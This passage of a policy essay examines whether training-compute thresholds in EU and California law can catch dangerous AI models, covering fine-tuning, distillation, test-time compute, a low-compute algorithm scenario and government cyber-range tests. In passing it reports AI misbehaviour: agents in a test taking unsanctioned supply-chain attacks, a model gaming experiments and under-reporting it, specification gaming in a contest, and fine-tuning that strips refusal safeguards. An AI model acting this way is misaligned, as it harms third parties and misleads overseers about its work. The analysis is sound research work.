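A regulator could in principle give reinforcement learning more weight than pretraining. But how much reinforcement learning helps depends on the base model and the quality of the scoring, and Epoch AI thinks researchers understand these interactions too poorly to build a reliable measure. Each extra operation may also help less as developers do more reinforcement learning, so a weight based on o1 could be far too high for a model from 2026.

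### Starting from someone else's parameters

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can continue training it on their own examples. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning does this with fewer computing resources by training a small set of additional parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

*MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests models as assistants for public-transport kiosks, reports that a fine-tuned four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 91.32 on the core tasks, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 90.63 and 90.00. Both versions of GPT-5.6 did better than the small model on the composite score and on adversarial cases. One pass of fine-tuning would take at most about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, even if the training examples came to 100 million tokens. The result shows that fine-tuning with little compute can match a frontier model on a narrow task, but there is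 little sign that it produces general ability.

Larger projects aim for broader ability. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes Thomson, a family of models for professional work. Its developers made it by further training two Qwen models, which have 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. The paper presents Thomson as evidence that many institutions can reach frontier performance this way. If so, they avoid paying for the original training run, which is usually the most expensive part of developing a model.

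Fine-tuning can also make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites research showing that fine-tuning can disable the safeguards that lead a model to refuse harmful requests.

The EU's rules count the compute used to train inherited parameters toward a model's total. But the Commission generally treats someone who modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If an open-weight model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, another company could use up to 10^25 FLOP to modify it without taking on a provider's duties. Above that amount, the modified model would count as having systemic risk because the original did.

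The Commission set the threshold at one third of the original model's training compute because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. R1-Zero shows that a smaller modification can also do this. The reinforcement learning that produced it from DeepSeek-V3 used a fifth of the original compute and raised the AIME score from 10% to 71%. If an outsider had downloaded DeepSeek-V3 and applied the same training, the modification would have fallen below the threshold. The Commission describes the threshold as indicative and says it may change its approach.

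California's definition has a similar effect. A fine-tuned model's compute total includes the original training run, so fine-tuning a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP produces another frontier model. But a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, that much compute themselves. On the plain wording, someone who adds 10^24 FLOP of training to another company's frontier model has no duties under the law.

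### More work at the time of use

A finished model can also do better if it spends more compute on each task. It can write out a longer chain of reasoning, check its work with software tools, or make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 23% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. But the user must be able to recognize a success, which is easy when a program either runs or doesn't, and much harder when checking an answer takes weeks of laboratory work.

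Repeated attempts can also shrink the gap between models. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on 467 tasks that require long sequences of calls to online services. The models' scores were within seven points of one another when one success in five attempts was enough, but spread over 44 points when all five attempts had to succeed. The formula explains this pattern. Two models that succeed 50% and 80% of the time are 30 points apart on a single attempt, but only three points apart when they need one success in five. If all five attempts must succeed, they score 3% and 33%. Someone who needs only one success may therefore find a cheap model almost as useful as an expensive one, though five attempts cost about five times as much to run as one.

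A test can underrate a smaller model by stopping it too early. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tests models on writing rules for detecting cyberattacks. DeepSeek-V4-flash ran out of messages on 12 of 50 tasks under the usual limit of 70, but on none under a limit of 250. With enough messages, the open-weight GLM-5.3-flash matched the strongest closed models at less than a tenth of their cost.

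Developers can also combine several models. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a system that combined the answers of six openly available models and beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chat responses. Each of the six took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Harned finds it unclear how compute thresholds would apply to such a combination.

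The EU's compute count covers only work done to improve a model before deployment, and California's covers only training and modifications. Neither includes the compute used to answer users. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or try repeatedly. Compute used for answers is unlikely to replace training compute equally well for every task. For example, repeated sampling can't help if the model never finds the right answer.

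Making many attempts with a smaller model can still be affordable. A model with 40 billion active parameters that makes 100 attempts of 20,000 tokens each uses 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, which is 20 times what a model with 200 billion active parameters would use for one attempt of the same length. A company with millions of customers would notice the difference, but an attacker with one important target could easily pay for the extra compute.

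### How far below the threshold are the best open-weight models?

Ansari also states that the most capable open-weight model is "several orders of magnitude" below the EU's training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Published estimates don't support this. They put DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each at between 30% and 40% of the threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B above it.

Three orders of magnitude below the threshold would be 10^22 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines list seven language models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and even these took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. For the best open-weight model to be that far below the threshold, it would need to have used less compute than any of these very small models.

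The leading open-weight models of late 2026 seem very unlikely to use as little as 10^22 FLOP in training, since the rough calculation for Kimi K3 gave 1.4 × 10^25. Ansari is right that a strong model can fall below the threshold, but the known examples are below it by a factor of about three.

### Whether a large run still has to come first

Defenders of thresholds can reply that these methods often depend on an earlier large run. Distillation, for example, requires an existing teacher model. If that teacher was the first model with a dangerous capability and took the most compute to train, distillation supports the first-arrival claim. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies. Epoch AI, despite its criticism, also expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the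 developers that spend the most on compute.

The reply works less well for the other methods. Fine-tuning requires an existing model, but that model may have been below the threshold. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that no teacher has solved, and longer reasoning requires no teacher. For these methods, defenders have to rely on the performance effect, which is that the leader can use the same methods on a larger model and should get more out of them.

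A larger model will plausibly show a dangerous capability before a smaller one can reach it through repeated attempts, but this gives a useful warning only if somebody tests the larger model thoroughly. Suppose the large model succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time and the small one 5%. The large model reaches a 92% chance of at least one success after 12 attempts, while the small one needs about 50, so the large model is ahead at any number of attempts. But an evaluator who gives the large model a single attempt may judge it too unreliable to be dangerous. An attacker who makes 50 attempts with the small model could then be the first to demonstrate the danger.

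Even when the large run comes first, the student can escape the filter. In the worked example, the teacher's developer has duties in the EU and California, but the student's total of 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP is below both thresholds. California encourages developers to report safety incidents involving models below its threshold but doesn't require it. The student also doesn't have to keep the teacher's safeguards, and its developer can release the parameters for anyone to modify.

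EU law partly addresses this, because a model can count as having systemic risk based on its capabilities. Harned points to this as an obstacle for a company that trains a large teacher outside the EU and sells only the student within it. But officials must first learn that the student exists and have reason to examine it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical way to check whether developers had used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold. Officials could learn from tests of the teacher which dangerous ability to look for, but they would still have to find out which other developers had trained students on its answers.

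## Could new algorithms need little compute from the start?

Distillation and fine-tuning start from a model that somebody has already trained, often at great expense. A new kind of learning algorithm might not need an existing model. If it reached a dangerous level of general ability in a small training run, governments would have no warning from an earlier, larger run, and compute thresholds would miss both the first such model and later ones that copied its method.

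### Byrnes's scenario

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that superintelligence will probably come from new algorithms that need little compute from the start. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. "Foom" is slang for a sudden jump to that level.

Byrnes doesn't expect large language models to reach general intelligence, however much compute and engineering companies put into them. But some algorithm can produce it, because the human brain runs one. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks they all use more or less the same learning method. The method must be fairly simple, since the instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees separated.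 Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers haven't found.

Byrnes guesses that a system built on it would need a thousandth of the training compute of the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new system would take about 2 × 10^22. A single gaming graphics card might be enough if the researcher could wait many months. Byrnes thinks a team would more likely use about ten H100s for a couple of weeks. If the chips run at a third of their top speed, that comes to

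10 chips × 14 days × 86,400 seconds × (10^15 ÷ 3) ≈ 4 × 10^21 FLOP

Even the higher figure is 1/500 of the EU's threshold. A threshold that low wouldn't work, because it would also cover all seven of the small language models listed in the European Commission's guidelines.

Byrnes also expects very little warning. Once the new kind of system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years. It might even get there within a single training run. The developers would probably still be testing the system at that point, so the public would never have used a weaker version. After the method became known, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system. Byrnes therefore thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew what every large data center was running. In 2025, Byrnes estimated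 that the new algorithm was probably 5 to 25 years away.

Valuable ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, which weakens the objection that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but lists a few ideas that could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. He also compares the algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found by 2025 despite a $1 million prize. These examples don't show that the algorithm exists.

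Another objection, from a commenter on Byrnes's post, is that several newer network designs match the transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests that they all face the same bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. A second commenter replied that the bottleneck might be specific to the approach these designs share. Both explanations fit the evidence, since nobody has yet built the kind of system Byrnes has in mind.

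### A human lifetime in FLOP

The brain offers a rough check on Byrnes's compute estimate. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how many operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does. Carlsmith relies most on estimating the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, given the right software.

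Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds. A brain that performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second would therefore use

10^15 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

in growing from a newborn to an expert adult. The table repeats the calculation for Carlsmith's range.

| Operations per second | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Compared with the EU's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | A thousandth |
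| 10^15 | 10^24 | A tenth |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | Ten times as much |

10^24 FLOP costs about $1.7 million if an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at a third of its top speed. Many start-ups could afford that. Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is near the bottom of the range.

But the calculation is weak evidence about AI. Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough to run a system as capable as the brain, and warned that training usually takes far more. One image classifier took about a billion times as many operations to train as it uses to classify a picture. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games, while a person who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. People evidently learn from much less experience than today's programs do. This makes a better algorithm seem possible, but it doesn't show how to write one.

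A newborn's brain also starts with wiring, drives and a way of learning that evolution shaped. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines, which draws on Carlsmith's work, puts the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history at about 10^41 FLOP. If developers had to repeat even a tiny part of that search, the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP would be far too low. Byrnes could fairly reply that developers need only the result of the search, which is small enough to fit in a genome. But they don't have that result yet, and until they do, the lifetime figure describes only what a brain needs.

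An algorithm that uses few operations could still need a large computer if it needs a lot of memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich once ran a brain simulation whose connection strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes, about the memory of 125,000 H100s. He didn't have that much memory, so the program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. A practical learning system may need much less detail, but if it doesn't, ten H100s won't be enough, however few operations it uses.

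### Would the first version be efficient?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues in replies under the post that the change would be less sudden than Byrnes describes. Greenblatt agrees that a very different kind of AI is possible but expects developers to build a worse version first. They might combine it with language models, or make up for its inefficiency with a huge amount of compute. Greenblatt therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

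In Greenblatt's example, an early version of a new algorithm needs 1,000 times as much compute as the brain uses in a human lifetime. On the central estimate of the brain's compute, that is 10^27 FLOP, well above both the EU's threshold and California's. The first dangerous system would then come from a very large run, as defenders of thresholds expect. If the compute needed then fell tenfold each year, 10^26 FLOP would be enough after one year and 10^25 after two. A fixed threshold would therefore cover the first dangerous system, but later ones could soon be trained below it.

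Another commenter supports Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Natural selection keeps a change only if it is useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm probably has many parts that were each useful on their own. Researchers who find some of these parts should get a partly capable system. The commenter admits that one part might supply most of the benefit. Another reply compares researchers to people copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed the engine through a long series of working machines, but the copy may not run until the last piece is in place.

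Byrnes answers that a partial system wouldn't impress anyone, because language models would already do everything it could do. Most of the work would go into getting past that point. Progress would be slow afterwards only if some obstacle allowed impressive results but still blocked superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and Byrnes can't think of one. If researchers got stuck, they could look for the missing tricks in the enormous literature on the brain.

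In the later essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes looks for support in the history of language models. A program called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 in training costs, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests this breakdown of the roughly 600-fold saving:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (faster code) × 8 (better data) = 600

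If improvements to the learning algorithm contributed only a factor of five in seven years, the transformer was already close to its best form when OpenAI trained GPT-2, and the first version of a new algorithm might be too. But the individual factors are guesses, and Byrnes calls the comparison weak evidence. Image recognition suggests the opposite, since the cost of training a classifier to a fixed accuracy fell about 200-fold in four years, partly because hardware got cheaper. Researchers had also been improving neural networks for text for years before GPT-2, so it was not a first attempt.

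Greenblatt seems more persuasive on this point, because first versions of complicated technologies usually waste resources, and developers with plenty of chips can tolerate the waste. Greenblatt doesn't rule out Byrnes's scenario, though, and gives about a 3% chance that a team with less than the equivalent of 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. That estimate assumes governments aren't holding the larger groups back.

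Greenblatt considers a less extreme jump more likely. There is perhaps a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a new method will suddenly deliver as much progress as two ordinary years, or about 400 times as much effective compute. Suppose the leading model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, Vladimir Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5. With the new method, a developer could match it with

3 × 10^26 ÷ 400 = 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP

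That is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold and would cost a little over $1 million in rented chips. A compute threshold could therefore fail badly even if Byrnes is wrong about how the brain works.

### Small models with narrow abilities

Small systems have already beaten much larger ones on particular tasks. One such task is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2025 Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. A slowly updating part of the network guides a faster one, and the model revises its answer repeatedly before giving it. They trained it from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, plus variants made by operations such as rotating the grids and swapping colors.

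Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then simplified the design in *Less is More* (2025). The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and working notes, updates the notes several times, revises the draft, and repeats the cycle up to 16 times. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports these scores.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 (harder) |
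|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Not public | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4 | Not public | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Training TRM takes about three days on four H100s. If the chips run at a third of their top speed, that is about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a 25,000th of the EU's threshold.

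The scores don't show that a small run can produce general ability. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini can also write programs and answer questions about chemistry, while TRM and HRM can't read a sentence. Their training includes the worked examples from the test puzzles, so they can't solve a new puzzle without more training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured HRM at 32% on hidden puzzles and found that an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well as HRM's two-part network. Much of HRM's success came from repeated revision and from training on the test puzzles' own examples. Both techniques are useful for a narrow task, but there is little reason to think either is the core of intelligence that Byrnes describes.

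A narrow system can still be dangerous if its one ability is dangerous. Biology is the main concern, because some models learn from DNA or protein sequences the way language models learn from text. Evo, from the Arc Institute and Stanford University, has 7 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA, which took about 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula. Its successor, Evo 2, has up to 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The protein model ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP. All three are below the EU's threshold and far below California's.

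King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used fine-tuned versions of the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. The experiment shows that a model trained with a small fraction of the EU's compute threshold can help specialists design viruses, and that no general-purpose model had to gain this ability first. It doesn't show that Evo could help an amateur make a weapon. The viruses don't infect people, and Evo's developers had excluded viruses of humans, animals and plants from the training data. The researchers also needed a well-equipped laboratory and a lot of skill in choosing which designs to try. President Biden's order set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological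 sequences. Evo 2 and ESM3 would have exceeded it, but the first Evo would not.

### Systems that keep learning

Developers today freeze a model's parameters before release, which fixes its training total. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning as it works, so its total would depend on when one stops counting and how many copies one counts together. Suppose a developer trains a system with 10^24 FLOP and releases 1,000 copies, each of which learns at 10^15 operations a second for a year. Each copy adds about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the copies stay separate, each remains at about a tenth of the EU's threshold. If the developer merges what they have learned into one model, its total is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that each business customer would want its own copy to learn from its own work, so there could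 be a great many separate totals. A regulator would also learn less from testing before release, because a copy could lack a dangerous skill when tested and then acquire it on the job.

### Who would find the algorithm?

Past discoveries needed little compute. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The table gives some examples, with the hardware converted to H100 equivalents.

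| Innovation | What it does | Total operations (FLOP) | Hardware (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Divides text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Relates all the tokens in a text to one another | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps values inside the network steady | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Makes better use of the chip's memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
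| ZeRO | Spreads training efficiently over many chips | Negligible | 50 |

Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any operations, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and a short test can check them.

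These figures leave out failed experiments, later work to confirm that a method holds up at scale, and whatever closed companies have kept secret. The compute used to develop new methods has also been rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If that continues, the typical such innovation will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which would put this research beyond most universities. But researchers with fewer chips might adapt by running smaller experiments and giving up sooner on unpromising ones.

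Even an algorithm that takes little compute to discover may come from a large lab. Google researchers invented the transformer, for example, and had far more compute than their experiments needed. A small team may also fail to notice what it has found. Josephson points out that researchers first tested multi-query attention in 2019 on small models, where memory wasn't a major problem, so its value became clear only as models grew. An algorithm that needed little compute to reach high ability would be easier to recognize, because a small experiment would show that it worked.

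Byrnes expects the discovery to come from people who experiment with toy models and publish their results, using language models as ordinary research tools. If AI systems make the discovery instead, the companies with the best models and the most chips have an advantage. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to measure how close AI is to making such discoveries. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method for training a model after pretraining and 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a better method. It compared their results with a human invention from January 2026 that neither model had seen. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced this human-invented method, in which a model learns from the text of error messages and other feedback as well as from whether it succeeded.

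On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from rerunning near-identical experiments until one scored well by chance. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training, but still didn't match its result. Putting known ideas into practice therefore seems to be an obstacle too.

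The budget in this test is close to the one in Byrnes's scenario, since ten H100s running for two weeks provide 3,360 GPU-hours. So the models had about enough compute to train Byrnes's hypothetical system once, but far too little to search for it. The test also covers only one research problem, and Epoch AI stresses that AI is improving very fast.

Other evidence is more favorable to the models. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 beat the best known result in a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible on one chip, though it also exploited loopholes in the rules. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic reports that Claude can now do the incremental work between major paradigm shifts and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.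 None of these results shows an AI system finding a new paradigm. But models that make experiments easier to run let people try more ideas, so AI could speed up the search for a new paradigm well before it can find one by itself.

### Would large developers get there first?

Defenders of thresholds can argue that large developers would soon be ahead again, because they could use a low-compute method too. A small team stays ahead only while its efficiency advantage is larger than the leader's compute advantage. If the team trains with 2 × 10^22 FLOP and the leader with 3 × 10^26, the team must be more than 15,000 times as efficient, and it loses that efficiency advantage once the leader adopts the method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that many past improvements worked better at larger scale, so the leader may gain even more efficiency from the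 method than the small team did.

How long this takes depends first on whether the method is public. OpenAI presented its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, about four months later. In that case, knowing that the method existed was enough for a capable competitor to build a similar model. A small team that announced nothing would give the leader no reason to look for its method. Byrnes thinks that a team far ahead of everyone else could gain months, but not years, by keeping its algorithm secret. Even developers who know a method may be slow to use it at full scale, as OpenAI was when it released GPT-4.5 without the new reinforcement-learning techniques.

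Suppose the method is public and the first small system, trained with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, is only as able as a skilled person. Greenblatt estimates how much more compute the next step might take from the history of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go and chess. He puts the increase from skilled human play to far beyond the best human at 30 to 300 times. If the same ratio applied here, training a system far beyond the best human would take between 6 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how long that would take if the chips run at a third of their top speed.

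| Compute needed (FLOP) | With ten H100s | With 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23 | 6 years | 2 days |
| 6 × 10^24 | 57 years | 3 weeks |

The leader would easily win that race against a team that used only its own ten chips. But a start-up could rent more, because the compute would cost about $1 million to $10 million. The leader might also spend weeks or months checking the method before committing a large cluster.

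Neither of these runs would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The leading developer could reach superintelligence first and still have no duty under a compute threshold, unless it chose to use much more compute than it needed. Large developers would probably want to use more, but the danger would already have appeared in the smaller run.

The reply fails if the first small system is already past the danger level. A larger developer might build something more capable a month later, but that would not make the first system less harmful. If the first system's developers had published the trained model, thousands of people might have copied it by then. Greenblatt expects early versions to be weaker and more expensive, which is the main reason to hope that events will happen in a safer order. Such versions would give large developers and governments time to see the new method working before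 anyone could use it cheaply, provided someone was watching for signs other than a large training run.

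## Does danger lie only at the frontier?

Even if the largest training runs always produce the most capable models, most of the danger could come from other models. That depends on whether a model is dangerous because it is more capable than all the others or because it has passed a certain level of ability.

A relative danger lasts only while a model is ahead, because nobody has tested its newest abilities or prepared for them, and the people and programs meant to stop it may not be good enough. The danger fades as society catches up, until the next leading model brings a new one. A fixed-level danger doesn't fade this way. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen can still do so after the frontier has moved on, and each new model at that level makes the same help available to more people.

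The AI policy researcher Helen Toner draws a similar distinction between policy targets in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A government that wants to know how fast developers are approaching human-level AI has a frontier target, so it can concentrate on the few systems that use the most compute. Stopping novices from attacking the power grid is a fixed-capability target, which gets harder to meet as the ability becomes cheaper to develop. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

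### Biological misuse, loss of control and cyberattack

Biological misuse is the clearest example of a danger that arises at a fixed level of capability. When OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to helping novices create known biological threats, Toner thought general-purpose models had nearly reached that level. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that people can run small models on their own hardware, where no company can see their requests or enforce safeguards. In October 2026 the UK's AISI reported a test of one possible protection, removing dangerous material from a protein model's training data. This worked, but later fine-tuning might undo it.

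Loss of control looks more like a relative danger. Overseers can use older, better-understood models to supervise a new one, so the newest model is the hardest to supervise. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI later examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people install. AISI had not previously seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about ordinary use. But in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

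Even so, cheaper training can spread the danger of losing control. If a leading developer finds its model uncontrollable and decides not to deploy it, less careful developers may later be able to build a similar one. Pilz and colleagues think this greatly increases the chance that somebody eventually builds an uncontrollable model. The danger stays at the frontier only if oversight methods improve quickly enough to handle the followers' models.

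Cyberattacks are a mixture of the two. An attack works when the attacker's ability exceeds the target's defenses, so a model that could break into a company in April may fail in October if the company has fixed its systems, but is as dangerous as before if the company has done nothing. A well-defended network may be at risk only from the newest models, while a neglected one is at risk from any model above a modest level.

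There is some evidence of harm from models behind the frontier. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. One of these hacking tools was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. Resold access could include frontier models, and the report doesn't separate attacks that used it from those that used open models, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from models behind the frontier.

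### What AISI's cyber tests show

The claim that dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest training runs is easier to examine for cyberattacks than for other harms, because AISI runs the same tests on many models. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model can get through an attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The range is weakly defended, and its builders deliberately left a way through it.

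Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the simulated attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Mythos Preview. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it with AISI, and it completed the range once in ten attempts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the model's parameters. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed the range.

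| Model | Access to parameters | Completed attempts | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Open | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best US models tested by July | Closed | 6 or 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 did something in July that no model had done before April, but it probably didn't match Mythos Preview. It averaged 17 steps, which is much closer to Claude Opus 4.6's average than to Mythos Preview's. The number of completed attempts is weaker evidence, because if Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview were equally good and had four successes in 20 attempts between them, Kimi K3 would get one or none of the four by chance about 29% of the time.

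A separate test puts Kimi K3 well behind the leaders. CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measured how far they could exploit each one. The best models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never achieved it. No public result on The Last Ones seems to exist for the newer GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so we can't date a full match with Mythos Preview's April result. In July, AISI warned that the lag it had measured, four to seven months, did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that closed models had made in April.

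AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, the NCSC reviewed the design, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

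AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and the range had no active defenders. The results therefore don't show that a member of the public could use either model to break into a well-run company. They still show a large improvement in ability since April, when completing the small, weakly defended network was new.

A model that nearly matches the leader on general benchmarks may still lack the leader's most dangerous ability. GPT-6 Astra is only four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's general index, but on Zero Energy, Astra succeeded every time and Sol never did.

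On both ranges, the first models known to succeed were at or near the frontier of general capability. But AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so another company's model might have been able to complete it earlier. The results support the claim that the most capable models develop dangerous cyber abilities first. They can't show that those models also used the most compute, because there are no public training compute totals for Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Kimi K3. Kimi K3's success also doesn't show that a small training run is enough, because a rough calculation from the model's size puts its training compute slightly above the EU's threshold.

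### One leader and twenty followers

A leader can be the first to reach every dangerous capability and still account for only a small part of the total risk. Suppose one developer trains the first model above a danger level, and its models have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A year later, 20 followers train models with the same dangerous ability. Each follower's chance is only 0.5%, a quarter of the leader's, perhaps because fewer people use its models. If the followers' risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe that year is

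1 − (1 − 0.005)^20 ≈ 9.5%

The table also shows what happens if society spends the year preparing. The new defenses prevent 80% of the catastrophes that the followers would have caused in one case, and only 10% in the other. The leader's risk stays at 2% throughout, because its newest models have abilities that nobody has prepared for.

| Case | Leader | At least one of the 20 followers | At least one of the 21 developers |
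|---|---|---|---|
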